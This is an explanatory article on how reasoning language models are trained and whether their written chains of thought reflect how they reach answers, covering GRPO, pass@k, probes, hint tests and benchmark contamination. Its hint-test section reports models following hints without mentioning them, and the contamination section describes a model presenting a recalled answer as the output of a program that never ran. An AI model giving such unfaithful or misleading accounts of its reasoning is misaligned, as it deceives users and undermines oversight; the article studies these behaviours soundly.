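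*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's first reasoning models, shows how deliberate this teaching can be. DeepSeek collected solutions from an earlier model, R1-Zero, and kept those that were correct and readable. People and a language model then rewrote them in a conversational style. R1-Zero tended to write "we" or no pronoun, but R1 more often writes "I", because DeepSeek thought users would find a first-person account more engaging. The company warns that this vivid style mainly reflects its own engineering and isn't evidence of human-like intelligence.

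A model trained on DeepSeek's examples learns both a style of reasoning and the habit of reasoning before it answers, whatever the question. In one example, the model writes a short block of reasoning to add 5 and 4. In another, it plans a poem before writing it.

Kou and colleagues found the same influence in 14 models that many different developers had fine-tuned on written reasoning. The base models hardly used "wait", but 13 of the 14 fine-tuned models did, and the median rate for the group was 3.54 per 1,000 tokens. The exception, NVIDIA's OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, tended to open sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead. These comparisons are observational, and the models also differed in other ways, but 13 out of 14 is hard to attribute to chance.

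### Reinforcement learning and the "aha moment"

In *zero-RL*, developers skip fine-tuning on examples and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, rewarding it for correct final answers. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the best-known case, and it led many people to believe that a model could learn to reflect from reward alone.

DeepSeek trained it with GRPO. For each question, the model writes 16 replies, and a program gives each a reward r, mostly by checking the final answer. The method then scores reply i against the rest of its group:

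Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose 4 of the 16 replies are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right reply scores 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens of the right replies more probable and those of the wrong replies less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reply scores 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

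Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its replies grew much longer. Ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "check", became five to seven times as frequent. One intermediate version stopped partway through solving an equation with nested square roots and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." Because nobody had shown the model how to reconsider a step, DeepSeek took such passages as a sign that it had learned to do so by itself.

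However, the template told the model to reason before answering, and DeepSeek gave a second reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers. The setup therefore required written reasoning and left only its content free. DeepSeek also acknowledges that its base model had seen a large amount of written reasoning in pretraining, including web pages with many answers generated by OpenAI's models. Outsiders can't check the reinforcement-learning problems because their sources are unknown, as *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) points out.

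Liu and colleagues gave the base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, 500 maths questions with R1-Zero's template. Some of its replies already contained "Aha!", "Wait, I'm overthinking" and proposals to check the problem again. R1-Zero did this more often, so the reward seems to have made an existing behaviour more common, but the replies in which R1-Zero reflected were not necessarily more accurate.

The timing of the "aha moment" is also less striking because some of the late rise in R1-Zero's use of "wait" may come from a higher limit on reply length. The model hardly used the word early in training, used it occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and used it much more after step 8,000. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a reply, and both length and accuracy jumped.

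Longer replies can be a side effect of the training formula. The common version of GRPO averages the score over the tokens of each reply. A wrong reply of 4,000 tokens gets only a quarter as much penalty per token as a wrong reply of 1,000, so training can make wrong replies longer. When Liu and colleagues removed this averaging, along with a second bias related to difficulty, wrong replies became much shorter and the model stayed about as accurate. DeepSeek's published formula for R1-Zero doesn't show the averaging, so how much the bias affected that model is unclear.

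### Higher accuracy without "wait"

If reward alone produced reflective wording, "wait" should appear in zero-RL models whose base models lacked it. Kou and colleagues compared models before and after 18 such runs, starting from nine Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Mistral base models. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose by a median of 42.9 points, but in 17 of the runs the trained model still wrote "wait" fewer than 0.05 times per 1,000 tokens. These are some of their results, with other kinds of training for comparison:

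| Model and training | MATH-500, before → after | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B, zero-RL (the exception) | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, fine-tuned on written reasoning | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
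| OLMo-3-7B, zero-RL from a base that used "wait" | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |

The accuracy gains partly reflect how the base models were tested, because some of the apparent learning was the recovery of an ability that the template had disrupted. Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scored only 10.8% because it did badly with the template used to test it. Liu and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with three different templates. The starting scores were very different, but after training on suitable questions, all three versions reached an average of about 40%.

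The trained models may still have checked their work even though "wait" is missing from their output. Kou and colleagues looked for substitutes such as "hmm" and "hold on" and found that none had taken its place, but a model can recheck a sum without using any such phrase. They caution against treating their count of these words as a measure of reflection.

In tests of power sampling that also used Qwen3-4B-Base, Zhang and colleagues found that zero-RL raised "Wait" from 0.3 to 5.7 uses per reply. Replies also doubled in length, so the rate rose from roughly 0.1 to 0.9 per 1,000 tokens. This seems to contradict Kou and colleagues, who trained the same base model with their own recipe and found that the rate stayed at about 0.03. The training problems were different, and Zhang and colleagues counted the word on harder AIME problems, where a model has more to reconsider. On those problems,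 the base model already used "wait" more often than the threshold of 0.05, so whether a model "lacks" a word depends on the test.

Reinforcement learning can also remove a phrase that a model picked up in fine-tuning. Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions that contained sentences beginning with "Wait,". The model then wrote the word 7.52 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of reinforcement learning, the model never wrote it in about three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. Nearly half of the fine-tuned model's replies had hit the length limit and earned no reward, which favoured shorter replies. But the word also nearly disappeared when the team raised the limit.

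Different RL recipes can have different effects on the same base model. The published zero-RL training of OLMo-3 multiplied the frequency of the word "wait", but a 400-step run with the team's own recipe slightly reduced it. Nobody has yet identified which difference between the recipes is responsible.

### Does "wait" mean that something is wrong?

A model could write "wait" more often regardless of whether the preceding reasoning contains an error. To test for this, Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions in two versions, one correct and one with a single arithmetic error. They let the model continue each version and recorded whether it wrote "wait" or a similar marker within two sentences.

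The *hit rate* is how often the marker follows an error, and the *false-alarm rate* is how often it follows a correct beginning. Two measures from psychology combine them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)
c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means that the word separates errors from correct steps better, while a lower c means that the model writes it more readily in general. For "wait" alone, the results were:

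| OLMo-3-7B | After an error | After correct steps | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 47.1% | 19.9% | 0.77 | 0.46 |
| After zero-RL | 73.7% | 25.4% | 1.29 | 0.01 |

Reinforcement learning therefore strengthened the link between "wait" and real errors. Kou and colleagues had predicted that the word would lose meaning as it became more common. It still followed a quarter of the correct beginnings, so a single "wait" is weak evidence of a mistake.

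The model may have become better at detecting errors, or it may now flag errors it could already detect. The test covers only planted arithmetic errors and doesn't record whether the model then corrected them.

Researchers often use another language model to count such corrections, but this can give the wrong trend. In one model's count, the share of sentences revising an earlier step fell from 26.0% to 12.9% during OLMo-3's zero-RL. A panel of people who read the same sample of 60 sentences found that the share rose from 1.3% to 15.9%.

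### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

The usual test is *pass@k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. A base model that solves a problem in 2% of its attempts will probably fail on the first, but it has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more frequent, the trained model should do better than the base model on one attempt, but its advantage should disappear as the number of attempts grows.

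That is what Yang Yue and colleagues reported in 2025, and Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in 2026 on 120 AIME problems:

| Attempts per problem | Qwen3-4B-Base | After zero-RL | Base model with some of the trained model's tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% | 19.0% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% | 41.7% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% | 67.5% |

The last column comes from a procedure that runs both models at every token. Where they favour different next tokens, the software uses the trained model's choice, and elsewhere it uses the base model's. The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet in the main experiment this recovered 90.5% of the gain from training. The base model can evidently write nearly all of a good solution if the trained model chooses a few of the tokens. Those few tokens have large effects, though, because each one changes the text that follows, and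 they nearly doubled the length of the replies.

Adding reflective words by a fixed rule did not have the same effect. Forcing "Wait" wherever the base model started a new heading after a formula lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%. A misplaced "Wait" can interrupt a solution that was going well. The trained model had learned which token to choose in a particular context, and three-quarters of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording.

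Pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes on these problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Models don't guess at random, but some of the base model's successes that come only after many attempts may rest on faulty reasoning. Zhang and colleagues also point out that 256 attempts can't cover everything a model is able to write, and that the mixed procedure doesn't prove that training created new solutions.

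Random rewards have also raised the scores of some Qwen models, which supports the view that training brings out what is already there.

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add ability comes from models whose entire training history is known. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. They then trained the models with reinforcement learning on problems of different lengths. They counted a solution as correct only if every step was right, to exclude lucky answers.

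On problems of familiar length, reinforcement learning raised the success rate on the first attempt but not over 128 attempts. On longer problems, it raised the rate over 128 attempts by as much as 42 points when the training problems were slightly too hard for the base model, at 11 to 14 operations. The models also got better at problems of 15 to 20 operations, which the base model almost never solved. Training on problems that were too easy or far too hard didn't bring these gains.

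Pretraining still had to supply the basic skills. In another experiment, the models had to apply their arithmetic to a new story setting. Reinforcement learning failed when that setting made up 0.1% or less of the pretraining text, but worked when simple examples of it made up 1%. With the same amount of computation, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest problems than reinforcement learning alone.

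Zhang, Neubig and Yue argue that the two sides of the dispute have tested different kinds of problem. Base models were trained on a lot of ordinary mathematics and code, so reinforcement learning adds little there except reliability. It can add more on problems just beyond those covered in training. This explanation fits the evidence well, although the models they tested had only 100 million parameters and the problems all came from one generator.

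It also fits how GRPO trains a model. When every reply in a group is wrong, the model learns nothing from that group, so it gets no signal from the problems that most need a new approach. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) identifies this as the barrier for standard methods and proposes overcoming it with a curriculum, a planned order of training problems.

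Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new skill. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) presents evidence that reinforcement learning improves small sub-tasks that the model can already solve, and that the model then combines them into solutions that the base model lacked. For example, suppose a problem takes 20 independent steps and the base model gets each right 60% of the time. It will complete all 20 about once in 27,000 attempts, so 128 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the success rate of each step to 95%, the model will solve the problem in 36% of its attempts. It can then solve a problem that was out of reach in practice, without having learned any new kind of step.

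## Do the written steps show how the model reached its answer?

The written steps often show only part of how the model reached its answer. A model can work out a step without writing it down, and it can write steps that don't affect its answer. GPT-4 solved nearly as many reflection problems when told not to write any steps, so it can't have needed the steps it usually wrote for most of those answers.

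A chain of thought is *faithful* to the degree that it reflects what produced the answer. It is *valid* if each step follows from the ones before. Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to judge both, and a chain can have one property without the other. A model may write a sound argument that it didn't use to reach its answer, or a faulty one that led it to a wrong answer.

### How much fits into one pass

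A transformer passes results upward from layer to layer. It can use what it computed for earlier tokens, but a result from a high layer can't return to a low one unless the model writes it as a token. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this constraint to define *opaque serial depth*, the length of the longest chain of operations, each needing the previous one's result, that a network can perform between one readable token and the next. Each operation may combine at most two numbers. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions but has a depth of three, because the network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of sums, then the last pair.

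For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, they calculate a depth of at most

11,322 + 20 × log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. At the longest text the model accepts, this comes to 11,662. Doubling the length of the text adds only 20, so a longer problem gives the model more to work out but almost no extra depth to do it in. A written token does much more, because it brings another pass with the full depth. The figure is a ceiling on tiny arithmetic operations, and a single step of reasoning may use up a great many of them.

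In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal prove, assuming widely believed conjectures about computation, how the number of written steps changes what a transformer can compute. A transformer that answers at once can't solve certain problems for inputs of every length, such as deciding whether one point in a network can be reached from another along one-way links. Written steps help little if their number grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. If the number grows in proportion to the length, a transformer can imitate any machine that reads a text while keeping track of a fixed set of states. With a polynomial number of steps, it can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

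These proofs concern problems of unlimited length and assume ideal parameters. They don't explain why ChatGPT lost track of three balls after three swaps, a problem that a large transformer could in principle handle in one pass. What a model can do without writing out steps also depends on what it has learned.

In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) measured how many steps a model can work through without writing them out. They used a puzzle in which several chains of equal length lead out from a central point. The model sees all the links in random order and the end point of one chain, and must immediately name the first point on that chain. Nothing near the centre distinguishes the chains, so the model has to trace the right one link by link. When trained on such puzzles, GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B learned to do this for up to five steps. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning switched off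 and examples in the prompt, did detectably better than chance at up to seven steps, but it was not reliable at that depth.

When models could write out the route, they learned to solve 20-step puzzles after only 20 training updates. When they couldn't, and training rewarded only the final answer, they seem to have had trouble discovering a long procedure. The number of layers was not the main obstacle. Models trained on five-step puzzles could later solve puzzles of up to eight steps without writing out the steps, and in earlier work small transformers that also trained on easier puzzles reached at least 15.

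Ward, Gould and Woodruff took a broader measure in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. They gave 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, questions from 43 benchmarks and had them answer without writing out any reasoning first. GPT-5.5 correctly answered about half of the questions that take a person three minutes. The human time for questions that models get right half the time has doubled roughly once a year, though the data are compatible with a doubling time of 167 to 691 days. Three minutes is a rough figure for silent reasoning, because some of the questions test factual recall and another language model estimated the human times for some benchmarks.

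Newer models can also benefit from tokens that carry no information. Wei and colleagues found in 2022 that a row of dots before the answer didn't help. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* reports that Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on fairly easy competition problems rose from 45% to 51% when meaningless text, such as a list of numbers, came before its answer. Filler gives the network more positions at which to work in parallel. But it stores no results, so it can't lengthen the chain of dependent operations, which may be why the gain is modest.

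### Correct answers before the end of the reasoning

If a model can solve part of a problem without writing out the steps, it should sometimes have the answer before it finishes writing. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three reasoning models of different sizes in 11 languages, using 250 school maths problems from GSM8K and a harder set from AIME. They let each model write its full reasoning, kept only the first 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of that text, closed the reasoning block and asked for the numerical answer.

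A model could get an early answer right simply by copying it from the visible text, so they also recorded how often the correct number had already appeared there. Their score is

∫ a(r) × (1 − g(r)) dr

where r is the fraction of the reasoning left visible, a(r) is the accuracy at that point, and g(r) is the share of correct cases in which the answer was already visible. For example, if the model is right 60% of the time at the halfway point and the answer has appeared in a quarter of those cases, that point contributes 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. In English, the largest model scored 0.53 on the school problems but only 0.06 on AIME. On the school problems in Swahili it scored 0.30.

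The score probably overstates how much the models worked out silently. In the rice cooker problem, a model whose reasoning stops at "2r = 160" has not yet written 80, so the score counts a correct answer entirely as unwritten reasoning, although only one division remains. The cleanest result comes from the test with no visible reasoning, where the largest model got about 20% of the school problems right on the first attempt in languages such as English, French and Chinese.

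A model that answers correctly without written reasoning might have memorised the answer. To check, Liu, Zhao and colleagues edited questions that a model had answered correctly without reasoning in at least one of ten attempts. When they changed one number so that the old answer no longer applied, the largest model still gave the old answer to 32% of the English questions in at least one of ten attempts. With reasoning allowed, this fell to 20%. About 10% of the edits had accidentally left the answer unchanged, so both figures are slightly too high. When they only reworded the questions, the model got 81% right without reasoning and 99% with it.

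So recall of the old answer explains some of the early successes, but probably not most of them. The test is weaker evidence that the model worked out the new answers, because the scores for changed numbers measure only how often it repeated the old one, and a wrong guess that differed from the old answer would count as a success.

The difference between the two sets matters most for studying unprompted reasoning. On a short school problem, a model may write steps towards a result it could have reached without them, but these models could almost never have reached their answers to AIME problems without the steps.

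### An empty reasoning block is not an empty page

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) tested a 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning. Its *NoThinking* method filled the model's reasoning block with one sentence, "Okay, I think I have finished thinking", closed the block and let the model continue. On two sets of formal theorem-proving problems, the model did as well as with full reasoning while writing less than a third as many tokens. On most of the other sets, which cover competition maths and programming, it was less accurate on a single attempt but caught up when given many attempts. These results are not further evidence of silent reasoning, because the model could still write out steps after the block was closed.

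However, the model still wrote out a solution step by step after the empty block. It skipped the long search before the solution, with its false starts and checks. The experiment shows that this search is often unnecessary, but the model may still need the written steps.

The result of their best-known comparison depends on the token limit. With a limit of 700 tokens, the model scored 51.3% on a set of competition problems without full reasoning and 28.9% with it. At that limit, a model that reasons at length often runs out of room and has to answer before it has finished. With about 3,500 tokens, full reasoning did better on the first attempt.

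Anyone who wants a direct answer for comparison therefore has to check the visible reply as well as the reasoning block.

### Reading the answer from inside the network

A *probe* is a small program trained to predict something from a network's internal activity. If a probe can predict a model's final answer from its activity at the first written step, the rest of the reasoning may add little. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-32B for 12 kinds of task and applied them at every point in the model's reasoning.

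In one task, the model has to say whether a digit occurs an odd or even number of times in a list, so guessing is right half the time. When the model had counted all but the last digit, the probe predicted its answer with a probability of 0.51. After the last digit, the probability jumped to 0.94. The change was more gradual in mathematics and logic, but the prediction still became reliable only near the end.

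On general-knowledge questions from CommonsenseQA and MMLU, by contrast, the probe could often predict the answer from the first few tokens. These early predictions were less accurate than the answers the model gave when it had to reply at once, so Xu, Yu and colleagues interpret them as a vague impression of the answer rather than the result of a silent plan. When they let the model skip its reasoning wherever the early signal was strong, it did so on 16.2% of CommonsenseQA questions and none of the counting questions, and its average accuracy across all the tasks hardly changed.

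These results suggest that Qwen3-32B does not begin with the answer to a maths problem and then justify it. But a probe can miss information that the model has. The maths problems had also been turned into multiple-choice questions, and the probe was trained to find the letter of the answer. A model might have worked out most of a solution without yet knowing which letter it matches.

A probe that succeeds can mislead too. While a model compares several candidates, it has to name them, and just before it writes a name, its internal activity must contain what it needs to produce that name. Han, Kim and Jeon (November 2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated this signal from a settled choice. They gave Qwen3.5-4B artificial puzzles with several possible answers and found places where it was about to name a wrong candidate before it had mentioned the right one. From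 the activity at those places, one probe tried to predict the next name and another the final answer:

| Target of the probe | Accuracy | Accuracy expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| The candidate named next | 96.6% | 23.4% |
| The final answer | 22.1% | 18.6% |

The final answer became readable only just before the model wrote it. Accuracy was 18% sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39% four tokens before and 86% one token before, then fell back to 39% two tokens after. On these puzzles, then, a strong reading mostly indicated that the model was about to write a name.

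Han and colleagues also report the opposite result for Qwen3-8B in its reasoning mode on MMLU questions, where probes read the final answer much better than the next candidate. The cause of the reversal is unknown because the model, the task and the type of probe all differed from the first experiment. The result is consistent with the finding that models favour an answer early on knowledge questions. Without comparing the final answer with another candidate, an early probe reading can't show when a model has settled on its answer.

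### Changing a step and watching the answer

Researchers can also test the written steps by altering them. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, an instruction-tuned model, and altered one step, for instance by changing a 2 to a 7 or asserting a wrong answer. They then deleted everything after that step and made the model continue. If the answer depends on the altered step, the error should carry through to the end.

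| Task | Accuracy before any change | Ignored the error | Corrected it openly | Gave a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.5% | 94.5% | 1.6% | 3.9% |
| MMLU | 74.8% | 41.5% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| BBH | 57.9% | 37.4% | 21.7% | 40.9% |

The two middle columns are uncertain because a language model sorted the replies, and its classifications changed greatly with its instructions. The last column is much more certain. The kind of error doesn't explain the trend either. Wrong numbers misled the model in 64.5% of cases on BBH's multi-step arithmetic, while misleading sentences did so in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K.

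Jia and Mu conclude that written steps don't contribute to the model's answer on easy tasks, but start to as tasks get harder for the model. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites earlier studies that also found reasoning more faithful when a model needs it to succeed.

Calling the steps "decorative" is too strong for GSM8K, because the question stays in view and the model can redo the altered calculation in its next line. ChatGPT did far worse on GSM8K when pushed to answer at once, which suggests that a model can do without any one step much more easily than without all of them. On MMLU and BBH, some of the changes were confident statements of a wrong answer, and a model that goes along with one of these may be following a stated answer rather than relying on a calculation.

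Cutting the reasoning short gives clearer evidence of unused steps. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) tracked the probability of each answer after every step in several families of reasoning models. The models typically switched between answers before becoming highly confident in one, often within a single step and well before the reasoning ended. Later steps did not change that answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy.

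This result holds up better against Han and colleagues' objection because it tests the answer a model gives when it stops, not only what a probe can detect. Liu, Zhao and colleagues saw the same thing in the written reasoning. Nemotron-32B, a reasoning model from NVIDIA, often wrote the correct answer within the first fifth of its reasoning and then continued. In such replies, the early steps may have contributed to the answer while the later ones, including many that begin with "wait", did not. The length of an unprompted chain of thought is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the model used.

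### Hints the model uses but doesn't mention

Researchers can also test whether the written steps leave out something that influenced the answer. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to one option. If the model switches to that option, the hint presumably influenced it, and a complete account of its reasoning would include the hint.

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, ran this test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions and six kinds of hint, in 41,832 runs. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint between 39.7% of the time (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% of the time (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale). An earlier study found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Across the 12 models, family and training mattered more than size. The percentages depend partly on the scoring, since three ways of classifying the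 same replies gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

In a keyword count, acknowledgements appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning blocks but only 28.6% of the final answers, so users who can't see the reasoning would miss most of them.

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini on medical questions with a wrong hint, which they followed in 74%, 80% and 85% of cases. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and the other two almost never did. The same omission can occur without a hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) cites an experiment in which changing the order of the answer options lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, yet the written explanations never mentioned the order.

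Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that an explanation can leave something out without misrepresenting it, since any short explanation of a large computation has to be selective. They repeated the hint test on three small models and, like earlier researchers, found that at least 80% of the explanations failed it. They then applied other tests to these explanations. In one, they replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In another, they trained the model to forget a single step. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed one of these other tests.

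They also sampled many replies to each question. When the hint was a professor's opinion, there was a close to 90% chance that at least one of 16 replies by Gemma mentioned it. When the hint was in hidden formatting or a pattern of black squares, sampling more replies hardly raised the chance of a mention. They take the first result as a sign that the model's explanations are often incomplete rather than false. This is a fair point about the model, but a user who reads only one reply may still not learn that the hint was used.

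The most useful finding is that a hint can act through the written steps even when those steps don't mention it. The hint changes what the model writes, and the new text then leads to a new answer. The steps contribute to that answer but omit why the model took them. The same can happen in an unprompted chain of thought. The model may have used every number it wrote down in its calculation, but chosen its method because of something in the prompt that it never mentioned.

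### Giving one model's steps to another

If written steps contain usable reasoning, another model should be able to use them. In *Reasoning that Travels*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave four weaker models increasingly long portions of reasoning from three stronger ones. The weaker models had to answer at once in one condition and could continue the reasoning first in the other.

Given the complete reasoning, the weaker models nearly matched the stronger ones. On AIME problems the remaining gap averaged only 0.17 percentage points, although one of the weaker models, Qwen3-0.6B, solved just 15.6% by itself. But the weaker models were mostly copying the answer from the reasoning. When they had to answer immediately, 94.5% of their first successes on AIME came only after the correct answer had appeared there.

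The condition in which the weaker models could go on reasoning is better evidence that the steps themselves help. In that condition, 88.1% of their first successes on AIME came before the answer had appeared. On logic-grid puzzles, whose answers have many parts, they needed to see an average of only 37.7% of the parts, compared with 82.8% when they had to answer at once. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, they often succeeded early in both conditions, probably because they already knew some of the answers.

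Transfer shows what the text contains, but it can't establish that the first model relied on it. A textbook solution would also help a weaker model, no matter who had copied it out. For unprompted reasoning, the AIME result does rule out the possibility that the steps are only filler around an answer reached in some other way, because filler would not help another model.

### Unfaithful steps and memorised answers

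A model can write an unfaithful chain of thought whether or not it remembered the answer. Suppose it solves the juggler problem by writing "half of 16 is 6, and half of that is 4". The answer is right but doesn't follow from the steps, a combination that researchers have documented in real models. The model may have recalled the 4 verbatim from a published copy of the problem. But it may also have divided 16 by four in a single pass, a much simpler calculation than the silent ones described above, or found the 8 internally and miswritten it. A hint elsewhere in the prompt could also produce the same text.

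The inference fails in the other direction too. A model that recites a memorised solution produces each line partly from the lines before it, much as a person reciting a poem uses each line to recall the next. If a researcher changes a line, the recitation may go off course and end in a wrong answer. The corruption test would then show that the answer depends on the written steps, even though the model has not worked anything out.

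## How can one tell whether a problem was in the training data?

The most reliable method is to search the training text, but most developers don't publish it. Without it, researchers can test the model, for example by giving it half a problem to see whether it writes the other half word for word. An exact match is strong evidence of *contamination*, the presence of test problems, their answers or near copies in the training data. But a model can learn from a text without being able to recite it, so failing to complete the problem is only weak evidence that it was absent.

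These are six common methods:

| Method | Access needed | Why it may raise a false alarm | Why it may miss contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search the training text | All of the text | Stock phrases match | Rewordings and translations don't match |
| Have the model finish a truncated problem | The model, ideally without a chat template | The ending is easy to guess | The model can't recite what it learned |
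| Ask for the answer to an incomplete problem | The model | The missing part wasn't needed | The model recalls the answer only from the full question |
| Have the model guess a removed answer option | The model and a multiple-choice test | The options follow a pattern | The model learned the question without its wrong options |
| Compare problems from before and after the training cutoff | The model and a reliable cutoff date | The newer problems are harder | The newer problems copy older ones |
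| Generate new problems | The model and a source of problems with checked answers | The new problems are of a harder kind | The new problems fit a familiar solution template |

A search program usually looks for a run of words that a test problem and a training document share. If it requires ten words in a row, it will find a pasted copy of the juggler problem but miss any translation and a version that begins "Of a performer's sixteen balls, eight are for golf". A shorter run catches more rewordings but also flags unrelated text that shares a common phrase such as "how many positive integers". Even a true match shows only that the model could have learned the problem.

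### Finishing a truncated problem

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested Qwen and Llama models on several sets of maths problems. They cut each problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text and let the model continue, with greedy decoding and no chat template. They then checked whether the continuation matched the missing text exactly, and whether it contained the correct answer. These are the percentages when the models saw the first 60%:

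| Test set (number of problems) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: text restored | Qwen2.5-Math-7B: correct answer | Llama3.1-8B: text restored | Llama3.1-8B: correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (500) | 54.6 | 53.6 | 3.8 | 2.4 |
| AMC, a school competition (83) | 42.2 | 43.4 | 0.0 | 1.2 |
| AIME 2024 (30) | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Minerva Math (272) | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 1.1 |
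| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version (100) | 0.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

When part of the text was missing from MATH-500 problems, Qwen restored it exactly in more than half of them. Skill at mathematics can't explain this, because an exact match requires choosing the same numbers and wording as the person who wrote the problem. Qwen restored none of the problems in LiveMathBench, which is newer than the model.

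The result depends on how much of the problem the model is given. When the models were given the first 80% of each problem, Llama correctly completed the text of 17.8% of the problems in MATH-500, and both models did so for 5% of those in LiveMathBench. Competition problems often end with a stock request, which a model can guess without having seen the problem before.

Correct answers to incomplete problems are weaker evidence that the problems were in the training data. For example, one MATH-500 problem is to find the distance between two points, and its second sentence only specifies that the answer be in simplest radical form. A model can solve the problem without seeing that sentence. The scoring also counts answers that are right by luck. Given 40% of the text of one AIME 2025 problem, Llama reached the correct answer through faulty reasoning.

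Llama3.1-8B is a poor comparison on this measure because it answered only 1.6% of the *complete* MATH-500 problems. Its instruction-tuned version answered 43.6% of the complete problems and 15.0% of those cut at 60%, so it kept about a third of its score. Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters, falling from 72.2% to 53.6%. The difference is still large, but much smaller than the gap between 53.6% and 2.4%.

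### Fluent reasoning after a recalled question

In one of Wu and colleagues' examples, Qwen2.5-7B, a general model from the same family, was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question, which is about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, exactly as it appears in MATH-500. It then explained how to find the values of n and gave the correct answer, 7. The number n has to divide 24, and 24 has seven divisors greater than 1. Llama continued the same words with a different question about divisors, added five answer options and chose one.

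Qwen evidently recalled the question, but it may still have worked out the answer. Once it had written the missing words, its context contained the whole problem, and counting the divisors of 24 is easy. Filling in a question's missing words therefore shows that the problem was in the training data, but not that the model recalled the solution.

A problem from AIME 2024 is more revealing. It asks for the number of triples of nonnegative whole numbers a, b and c for which

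a + b + c = 300
a²b + a²c + b²a + b²c + c²a + c²b = 6,000,000

Qwen2.5-Math-7B received the text only up to the word "satisfying", which comes before both equations. It supplied both equations, including the number 6,000,000. It then expressed c as 300 − a − b, proposed a Python program to try the possible values of a and b, and wrote the correct answer, 601, as the program's output, although no program had run.

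A person can find the answer without a computer. Given the first equation, the second is equivalent to

(100 − a)(100 − b)(100 − c) = 0

so at least one of the numbers must be 100. If a is 100, then b + c = 200, which allows 201 triples, and the same holds for b and c. The triple with three hundreds appears in all three counts, so the total is 3 × 201 − 2 = 601. The model wrote none of this. Its program would have had to check about 45,000 pairs, and the model wrote no result for any of them. It almost certainly recalled the 601, even though the text around it reads like a complete solution.

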